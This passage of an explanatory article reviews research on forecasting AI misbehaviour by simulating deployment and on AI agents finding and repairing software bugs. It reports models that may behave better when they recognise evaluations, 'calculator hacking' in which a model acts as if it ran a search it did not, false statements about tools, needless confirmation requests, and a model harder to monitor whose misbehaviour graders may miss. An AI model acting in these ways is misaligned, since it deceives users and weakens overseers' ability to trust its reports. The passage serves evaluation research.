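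One advantage is that the replayed conversations don't look like tests. A model may behave better if it recognises an evaluation. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

In 13 cases, the rate of a category of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where it recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed to 20 correct predictions out of 27 for the simulation and 16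 for the existing test.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation.

A harder test is whether the simulation predicts better than assuming that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues registered this comparison in advance for GPT-5.4, and the simulation did not pass. It was better than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the results as cases per 100,000 replies.

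| Behaviour | Rate in the previous release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

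By a simpler measure, the ratio between forecast and actual rates, the simulation was more accurate than the previous release's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The previous release's rate is a good forecast when little changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, and so can't tell which forecast to use for each.

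The researchers revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release to make the simulation more realistic, but before they looked at the results. The original forecasts also failed to beat the previous release's rates.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so the method could have revealed a new kind of failure before any user encountered it. The evidence for this is a single case, because calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

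The same behaviour produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled. Errors this large were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5.

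Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of error. To measure the effect of the simulated environment, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations and compared them with its original replies. To measure the effect of changes in what users ask, they compared its simulated replies in those conversations with its simulated replies in conversations from GPT-5.2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves users. They have since corrected this.

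Tools are harder to simulate, because a coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had only the conversation to work from, a model trying to pick out the real recording chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original recording, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

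OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol did. These counts depend on the accuracy of the grader, which for some categories relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so the drop in warnings could partly reflect misbehaviour that the grader missed.

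### The smallest rate a simulation can detect

Detecting rare behaviours by replaying conversations still requires a large sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, a behaviour with exactly that rate would appear once on average, but would be absent from 37% of such samples.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. When Williams and colleagues checked real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed their search would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that checking about 700,000 conversations could rule out new kinds with a rate above 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the total chance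 of missing one is 5%.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more risky conversations and correcting for their overrepresentation afterwards, which is importance sampling again. That would require knowing which conversations are risky.

### When future queries differ from past ones

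Extreme-value forecasts and deployment simulation both assume that future queries will resemble the ones already collected. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where this assumption fails, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in the password game. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment, because they can differ only in queries so rare that they barely affect those measures. Checking that recent queries resemble older ones therefore provides little assurance about the most dangerous query in a billion.

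Old conversations can still be useful for forecasting more common failures. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. OpenAI reports in a companion post that the forecasts were worst where people's use of ChatGPT had changed most, especially for technical work and tasks the model carries out as an agent.

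Rates can also change without a new release. In many categories, they varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this, but a forecast based on several months of conversations could still be out of date by release day. Using the most recent conversations should help.

The ChatGPT study left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover them. A new tool can lead people to make requests that don't appear in any earlier conversation. Because the simulation regenerates one reply at a time, it could also miss failures that develop only when a model works for a long time.

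Neither method can observe a failure that occurs only on a future date. Suppose an AI agent sets renewal dates with the faulty Python line from earlier, which crashes only on 29 February. OpenAI's sample ran from August 2025 to March 2026, which included no leap day, so replaying all 1.3 million conversations with their original dates would never trigger the crash. A grader might still notice the faulty line by reading it.

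Extrapolation would do no better. The line works every time on all other days, so the elicitation probability is exactly zero for every query in the test set. Its logarithm is therefore undefined, and there are no near misses to extrapolate from. The flight plan that stopped the NATS program was the same kind of trigger, since the 15 million plans before it gave no sign that the program was getting closer to failure. A tester could expose the crash by moving the clock forward, but only if they already suspected that date.

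## How well AI agents find unreported bugs in code

AI agents can now read whole codebases, so they might find latent faults, like the leap-day bug in the Python line, before anything triggers them.

Finding unreported bugs is harder for an AI agent than fixing reported ones. A report usually describes the wrong behaviour, and often how to reproduce it. The agent can turn the report into a failing test, then change the code until the test passes. Without a report, the agent has no failing test, doesn't know which file to read and can't tell when it has finished. The results are also harder to score because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program. A finding that matches no known bug could be a false alarm or a real bug that nobody had recorded.

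### With and without a report

In *Active-SWE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much bug reports help AI agents fix bugs. They restored old versions of open-source code containing bugs that developers later fixed, and asked agents to repair the bugs with or without the original report. On one set of bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 59% with reports and 26% without them. GLM-5.2, an open model, fixed 58% with reports and 17% without. On the full set of 400 tasks, all without reports, the best result was 20%, from Claude Opus 4.8.

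The agents still had a large hint, because the researchers told them which files to review, and those were the files that the real fix had changed. When the researchers added 20 other files to the list, GLM-5.2's success rate fell from 15% to 10%. When they listed every file in the repository, it fell to 2.5%. (All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the sample was probably about 40 tasks and the last figure a single success.)

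Reviewing a few files at a time helped GLM-5.2 a little. In two mature projects with ten known bugs each, it fixed three of the 20 bugs this way and none when it reviewed everything at once.

### Eighteen months of fixes as an answer key

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole repositories. They took 20 Python, JavaScript or TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025, then used language models to sift the 13,254 changes maintainers made over the next 18 months. They kept the 2,457 bugs that these changes had fixed and that were already present at the start.

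Recall is the share of the listed bugs that an agent reports, and precision is the share of its reports that match a listed bug. A language model decides whether a report and a fix describe the same bug, and it was about 98% accurate on pairs that experts had checked. The list is less reliable. One manual check of 100 entries rejected 12, for example because the bug did not exist at the start.

When simply asked to audit each repository, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs across all 20 projects and GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65. Each found less than 1% of the bugs on the list. The researchers then split the code into 740 small groups of files and ran a separate session on each, with a description of the project and excerpts from related code. Both models then found about 8% of the listed bugs.

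The table shows results for nine of the ten models, using this method and each model's best-scoring level of reasoning effort for recall.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Bugs reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8,372 | $164 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 15.8% | 7.0% | 6,029 | $120 |
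| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | $73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 6.9% | 4,204 | $655 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.8% | 6.4% | 3,867 | $493 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3,093 | $224 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 |

The researchers ran the tenth model, Claude Opus 5, on only five repositories to save money. Its recall was 21.2%, about the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort on those five. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model, so newer models may do better.

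Models with higher recall mostly got it by reporting more bugs. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its recall from 5.3% to 17.3% and its cost from $8 to $131, but its precision stayed close to 7%, so it reported more bugs without getting better at picking out the ones that maintainers fix.

Recall also varied widely by project, averaging about 3% on sqlglot, which translates database queries, and 41% on liquidjs, which fills in web page templates. An average across projects is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs an agent will find in a particular codebase.

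Some models may have seen the later fixes during training. Seven of the ten models have published training cut-off dates, all within the 18-month period. If these models had memorised fixes, they should have been better at finding the bugs that maintainers fixed early in that period, but Paina and colleagues found no significant sign of this. The test can't rule out memorisation in the other three models, whose training data could cover the whole period.

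### Why low precision does not mean false alarms

Precision here counts only reports of bugs that maintainers had fixed by July 2026, so at a precision of 7%, the other 93% of reports may still be correct. From the pace of fixes, Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers will fix between about 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would score a precision of only 26% to 47%, because maintainers had not yet fixed most of them.

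To find out how many reports described real bugs, the researchers sampled 100 from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of other models, which had to demonstrate a bug on a realistic input to confirm it. The panel confirmed 96% of the reports that matched the list and 84% of those that did not. So of 1,000 typical reports, about 70 match a later fix, 780 describe real bugs that nobody has fixed, and 150 are wrong.

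The panel probably confirmed slightly too many reports. One of the researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The panel had confirmed all 103, but also 9 of the 34 rejected reports and 35 of the 43 uncertain ones. The researcher confirmed 75% of the reports they could decide on. By the panel's count, false alarms made up about 5% of the reports it could decide on from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% from Claude Sonnet 5.

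Active-SWE also shows that developers' records miss many real bugs. Human experts found that only 9.6% of the valid bugs GPT-5.5 revealed matched recorded ones. The figure was 48% for Claude Opus 4.8, which revealed fewer valid bugs.

Even a valid bug may not be worth anyone's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would still be unfixed after ten years, so reporting more bugs mostly adds to a backlog.

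### Which kinds of bug agents find

Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs into 33 types and recorded what it takes to trigger each one. The table compares some of the shares. The agents' figures are averages over 14 combinations of model and reasoning effort.

| Type of bug, or what triggers it | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
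| Unhandled degenerate value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Trigger: a specific input | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| Trigger: a specific environment, such as one operating system | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Trigger: timing, simultaneous tasks or heavy load | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Visible only in the interface or the finished output | 3.8% | 0.7% |

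A careful reader can see a wrong comparison in the code, but a missing branch leaves no faulty line, so finding it requires knowing that the program should accept that kind of input. Agents often report faults involving legal boundary values, such as the leap-day fault in the Python line. They under-report bugs like the NATS fault, which was a missing condition for a flight plan that the rules allowed.

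However, these shares are of lists of different lengths. An average run reported about 400 missing branches, almost as many as the 439 that maintainers fixed. Agents can find this type of bug, but they tend to find different examples from the ones maintainers fixed. Paina and colleagues found that, across the 28 bug types with enough examples, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically matched each other 6.3 times as closely as they matched the maintainers' list. The ratio was at least 2.9 for every type.

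The researchers suggest that people tend to fix bugs they notice when running the software, while agents mostly read the code. Maintainers may also have heard about many of the missing branches from users who needed them. If so, the list partly reflects what users do with a program, which is information the code doesn't contain.

An agent might find more of these bugs by operating the software as a user would. For *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks from real bug fixes in web applications, focusing on bugs that appear only after several steps of interaction. The best of 15 agents passed 59% of the tasks, and nine passed fewer than half. These scores aren't comparable with recall in PROBE, because each task is built from a known fix and doesn't require the agent to find all the bugs in a repository.

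### What repeated runs add

Runs of the same model often report different bugs. On average, 57% of the bugs reported in one run of GPT-5.6 Luna also appeared in another run, compared with 63% for Muse Spark 1.3. Combining several runs therefore finds more bugs, but the gains shrink quickly with each added run.

One run of Muse Spark found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs. Five runs together found 26.7%, more than any single run of any model. If each run had an independent 15.9% chance of finding each bug, five runs would find 1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵, or 58%. They found fewer because the runs kept finding the same bugs.

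Different models also tend to find the same bugs. Paina and colleagues grouped the maintainers' bugs by how many of nine Luna runs had found them, then checked how often other models found the bugs in each group. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that all nine had missed. If Luna's results had no predictive value beyond the type of bug, both rates would have been between 12% and 17%. A team that adds a second model is therefore unlikely to find most of the bugs the first one missed.

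Repeated runs can also help filter out false reports. Keeping only the bugs reported in all ten Luna runs raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5% but lowered recall. The runs cost about $15 each, but identifying the duplicates among their 27,737 reports cost $1,007.

The combined list grew from 5,689 distinct reports after five runs to 7,472 after ten, and was still growing. The statistical model that best fitted these counts predicts growth without limit. If that model keeps holding as runs are added, almost all new reports would eventually have to be wrong, because a fixed repository contains a finite number of bugs.

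### Writing properties and searching for counterexamples

Another approach gives the agent something that an unreported bug lacks, a test that fails. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, combined a coding agent with Hypothesis, the property-based testing tool that missed the disagreement between the two 18-month functions. The agent works in six steps:

1. Identify whether the target is a function, a file or a larger module.
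2. Read its code and documentation, and look at how other code uses it.
3. Propose properties that the code claims to have, such as "decoding an encoded value returns the original".
4. Write tests that generate many inputs and check each property.
5. Run the tests, and decide whether each failure is a bug or a mistake in the test.
6. Report any bug with a short script that reproduces it and, if possible, a fix.

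One bug the agent found was in a software kit for Amazon's cloud, in a function meant to split a dictionary (a set of labelled values) into smaller pieces. The agent tested whether joining the pieces restored the original. Given five entries, a to e, and a piece size of two, the function returned three pieces that each contained a and b. The agent also found a bug in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones when the mean was 100 million or more. The maintainers of both projects accepted fixes.

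The researchers ran the agent on 100 Python packages using Claude Opus 4.1, an older model. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid bugs could plausibly be from 42% to 70%.

Maaz and colleagues calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, but this is probably too low because they drew their sample after discarding the fifth of the reports that an automatic grader had scored lowest. If none of the discarded reports was valid, the cost would be about $12.40. The grader was useful for choosing which reports to read first, since 18 of the 21 with a perfect score were valid.

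The agent can also get the specification wrong. It tested a date library's Easter function with the property that Easter always falls on a Sunday, and found that one method returned Friday 19 April 2480. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, though confusing. That method gives the date in the older Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind the Gregorian one by then. The library's Orthodox method returned the same day in the Gregorian calendar, Sunday 5 May 2480. The agent had reported that date as an error too, because it assumed that Easter can't fall in May.

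Paina and colleagues ran this method on PROBE's ten Python projects, using GPT-5.6 Luna. It found 0.9% of the maintainers' bugs, compared with 6.1% for the team's own file-by-file method. It reported fewer bugs (97 compared with 1,412), but a larger share of them matched the maintainers' list (15.5% compared with 6.7%). Its recall was low partly because the instructions tell the agent to concentrate on a few well-supported properties. A run with more reasoning produced 180 reports but the same recall.

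### Which bugs escape testing

If certain features of code predict which bugs survive testing, agents could check code with those features first. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 bugs found after a release with 7,128 that developers caught before release in the same projects, which were written in C, C++ or Java. For each bug, the researchers measured the size, complexity and history of the faulty function.

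The clearest difference between escaped and caught bugs was the age of the code. In a random pair of one escaped bug and one caught bug, the escaped bug is in the older code about 81% of the time in C and C++, and 69% of the time in Java. Size and complexity differed much less. Cotroneo and colleagues argue that old code accumulates unwritten assumptions about how its parts interact, and that tests of the current version don't recreate the conditions that violate them. Escaped bugs also took longer to resolve, with a median of 25 days compared with 14 in C and C++, and 28 compared with 14 in Java.

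Part of the age difference may come from the definition of an escaped bug. Developers often catch a bug soon after writing the code, while a bug that users report has stayed in the code at least until a release. Old code may therefore contain more escaped bugs because they have had longer to surface, and its age would then explain little about why the tests missed them.

PROBE removed each project's revision history to keep later fixes from leaking into the test, so its agents could not use that history to find old code that developers had often repaired. An agent working for a real maintainer would have the history and might do better by concentrating on such code, but PROBE did not test this.

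### Reproducing familiar bugs

Models also write bugs, some of which are copies of old ones. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of faults in Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared the next line it wrote with both the historical bug and its fix.

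In one example, a function needed to trace the outlines of two shapes, p1 and p2. The original programmer wrote p1 both times, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched or more closely resembled the fix and 149 that matched or more closely resembled the bug. The rest resembled neither. Of GPT-4o's 184 buggy lines, 152 (83%) matched the historical bug exactly. Guo and colleagues report an average exact-match rate of 44% across the models, but their counts add up to 415 of 1,043, or about 40%.

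All seven models are now old, and the researchers compared text without running any code, so a line that only resembled a bug may have worked. Exact copies of the bugs suggest memorisation, but GPT-4o also reproduced 151 of the fixes exactly, so it had probably seen both versions. Some matches could also occur because the code before the faulty line leads a model to make the same mistake as the programmer, as with p1 and p2.

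A model that rates a faulty line as the most likely continuation may also flag that line less often in a review. Guo and colleagues didn't test the models as reviewers, so the size of any effect is unknown.

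## Repairing faults in software

Once a tester has found a fault, someone has to change the program so that the failure stops and nothing else breaks. In automated program repair, software writes that change, and today the software is usually a language model. The work has five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure with a test that fails because of the bug and will pass once the bug is gone. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) calls this a bug reproduction test.
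2. Locate the faulty code.
3. Propose a patch, which is a change to the code.
4. Validate the patch by running the new test along with all the old ones.
5. Release the patch to a few machines first, and watch for new failures.

The place where a program crashes may be far from the fault. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case that Google DeepMind's repair agent worked on. The crash report showed a program running past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in an XML file.

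Rushing the last step of a repair can make an outage worse. While repairing the leap-day fault that stopped Azure in 2012, Microsoft's engineers sent an update to seven groups of servers at once. The update combined two incompatible components and disconnected virtual machines that had still been working.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

An overfitted patch passes every available test but does not correctly repair the fault. Suppose a billing program gives February 28 days in every year, so it crashes on 29 February 2024. The developers already have a test checking that February 2023 has 28 days, and they add one checking that February 2024 has 29. All three patches in the table pass both tests.

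| Patch | 2023 | 2024 | 2028 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days in 2024, otherwise 28 | 28 | 29 | 28 (wrong) | 28 |
| 29 days if the year divides by 4, otherwise 28 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 (wrong) |
| Full Gregorian rule | 28 | 29 | 29 | 28 |

The first patch would fail a test for 2028, but the second would pass because it treats every fourth year as a leap year. To catch the second patch's error, developers would need to test 2100 or compare the patch's results with a trusted date library's across a 400-year span.

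*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* reports that an agent writing both the patch and the reproduction test produced reproduction tests for at least as many bugs as an agent that wrote only tests, without lowering its rate of plausible fixes. Combining the two jobs saves effort, but a test written alongside the patch is weaker evidence that the patch is right, because the agent can put the same misunderstanding into both.

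Researchers measure overfitting by reading the patches that passed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRepair*, did this for a repair system tested on Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs that Guo and colleagues used. The system works as follows:

1. It cuts the failing test down to the line that fails and the lines that line depends on.
2. It runs this shorter test, records which lines of the program execute, and keeps only those that affected the result.
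3. A language model reads both extracts and writes a patch.
4. If the patch fails any test, the model receives the failed patch and the error messages and tries again. It gets up to three tries in a row, and can start afresh up to five times.
5. Once a patch passes, the model writes up to ten variations on it, and the system keeps those that also pass.

One of the bugs shows why the first two steps matter. A Java text object stores its characters in a buffer that can be longer than the text. After a test deleted the word "three", the old characters were still in the buffer, and a search found the deleted word at position 6. A model given only the failing search attributed the bug to the search loop and wrote an overfitted patch. When it was also given the deletion and the line that shortens the text, it could infer that the search should stop at the end of the text.

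With DeepSeek-V3, an older model, CausalRepair produced patches that passed all the tests for 365 bugs. The researchers judged 313 of these repairs correct and the other 52 (14%) overfitted, meaning that they passed the tests without correctly fixing the bug. When the researchers reran ReinFix, an earlier system, with the same model, 116 of 352 repairs (33%) were overfitted. CausalRepair can return several patches for one bug, and the researchers appear to have counted a bug as correctly repaired if any of its patches was right, so a developer may still have to pick out the correct one.

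The 313 correct repairs are 65% of the 483 bugs whose fix lies within one function, and each cost an average of $0.029. However, the researchers gave the system the location of each fault, so it skipped the second step of the repair loop. These well-known bugs may also have been in the model's training data. CausalRepair fixed 289 of the same bugs when the code was rewritten to make them harder to recognise.

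*Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ReinFix, which searches past repairs for help in fixing new bugs. One bug involved negative zero, which computers store separately from ordinary zero. The faulty code converted a number to an integer and checked that the value stayed the same. Negative zero passes this check even though it loses its sign. A past fix for a similar problem included an explicit check for negative zero. A library of old fixes can therefore supply boundary cases that the failing test doesn't explain, provided that someone has encountered them before.

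### What a model needs to correct itself

A model that revises its own work can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the chance that revision fixes a wrong one, and r the chance that it spoils a right one. The share that are right after revision is:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Revision helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ar, where a is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and r is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a model starts at 50% accuracy, f only has to be greater than r. At 95%, f has to be more than 19 times r, so self-correction gets harder to justify as the first answers improve. A reliable failing test removes this problem because the model then revises only programs that are wrong.

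In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two. When the researchers used the known answers to stop GPT-3.5 from revising correct work, its accuracy rose to 84.3%, which suggests that it could often fix mistakes but couldn't identify which answers contained them.

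*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) studied models that saw how a program had failed its tests, explained the fault and then attempted a repair. This was often little better than using the same amount of compute to write new programs from scratch. Although the tests showed that a program was wrong, GPT-4 often misdiagnosed the fault. It repaired 33% of programs using its own explanations and 53% using explanations by human programmers.

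Developers train reasoning models to write out long working and reward them for correct final answers, so the training reinforces checking when it helps the model correct a mistake. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 models describes one that began to re-examine its own steps during such training without being given examples of doing so.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors in either a model's own earlier output or a user's message. On average, 14 models without reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89%, so the models were able to correct their own errors but often didn't. Tsui found that reasoning models had this problem much less.

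The 2023 results therefore no longer hold as a general claim about self-correction, but a second look is still unreliable on large pieces of code. When Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2 Codex to look for bugs in finished patches, its confidence fell about as much for good patches as for bad ones, which gives an agent little guidance about which patches to revise.

Another model's critique can add information if the critic is stronger or looks at something different. Olausson and colleagues got better repairs from weaker models by giving them a stronger model's explanations. CodeMender uses a model to compare the original and changed code, and revises its patch when this critic finds that the behaviour has changed. But a critic can raise false alarms, and it may miss the same bugs as the first model, as different models tended to do in PROBE.

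Test results are better feedback because they come from running the program. CausalRepair correctly fixed 313 bugs. DeepSeek-V3 alone, given as many attempts but no test results, correctly fixed about half as many (Wu and colleagues report both 146 and 157). CausalRepair also chose which code to show the model, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the test results.

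### Repair in real projects

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested fully automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs into which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. Together the systems found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 others that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of those. These totals combine all seven systems, and no single system did as well. The average cost was about $152 per task.

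CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, after six months of development. Some projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender can validate a patch by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, by feeding the program large numbers of generated inputs (fuzzing), or by using an SMT solver like the one behind DateSAT. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the reviewers or the projects rejected.

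Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. When OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), the system then checks that the patched code compiles, no longer crashes on that input and still passes the project's tests. The system covers only memory faults in C and C++, and Google's engineers still review the patches during the trial phase. Memory faults suit this approach because a crash is easier to detect than an error such as a date that is wrong by one day.

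### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

The people who maintain a program may also reject a patch that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

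Some of these patches were overfitted, meaning they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark whose grading criteria include correctness, the quality of any new tests, and whether a change stays within its proper scope. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted score.

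Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced that model in November. These are average scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would merge 45% or 49% of the changes. The tasks also include new features and performance improvements, so the scores don't measure repair alone.

One of the requirements is to fix a bug everywhere it occurs. The task describes the bug in one part of the code but doesn't mention that a similar part also has it, so an agent that repairs only the reported failure leaves the other in place. Harder requirements like this may help explain why the gap between models has grown. Kimi K3 was 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 of the benchmark and is 28 points behind on version 2.0, though the newer tasks are also larger.

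Human repairs have similar gaps. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and audits often found edge cases that the merged changes had missed. In one project, an auditing agent found a security flaw in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

### Finding outruns fixing

AI agents now report security flaws much faster than maintainers repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to search for flaws in widely used software. By 2 November, the models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 marked as fixed. The ledger also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing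 Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), it also listed 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that had no recorded fix.

The figure of 217 is probably too low. On its dashboard for the same date, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. A similar gap existed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. VulnCheck's most striking result is that Anthropic added 11,813 findings in two months while recording only 15 more fixes. The 15 comes from the ledger, and the dashboard shows 208 more fixes over the same period.

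The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* showed 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026). By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had risen from 1,499 to 4,458.

Checking the reports takes much of the effort. Anthropic pays outside security firms to do this, and they had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates, confirming 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 of the reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were low severity. His results come from one project, and he applied a stricter test, since a real bug need not be a vulnerability, but they show how much of the checking can fall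 on a maintainer.

Companies that repair their own products seem to be coping better than many open-source projects. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Such companies have paid staff who know the code and can approve changes, and many open-source projects don't. Automatic patches would save volunteers time only if reviewing a patch were faster than writing one.

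### Agents that edit their own program

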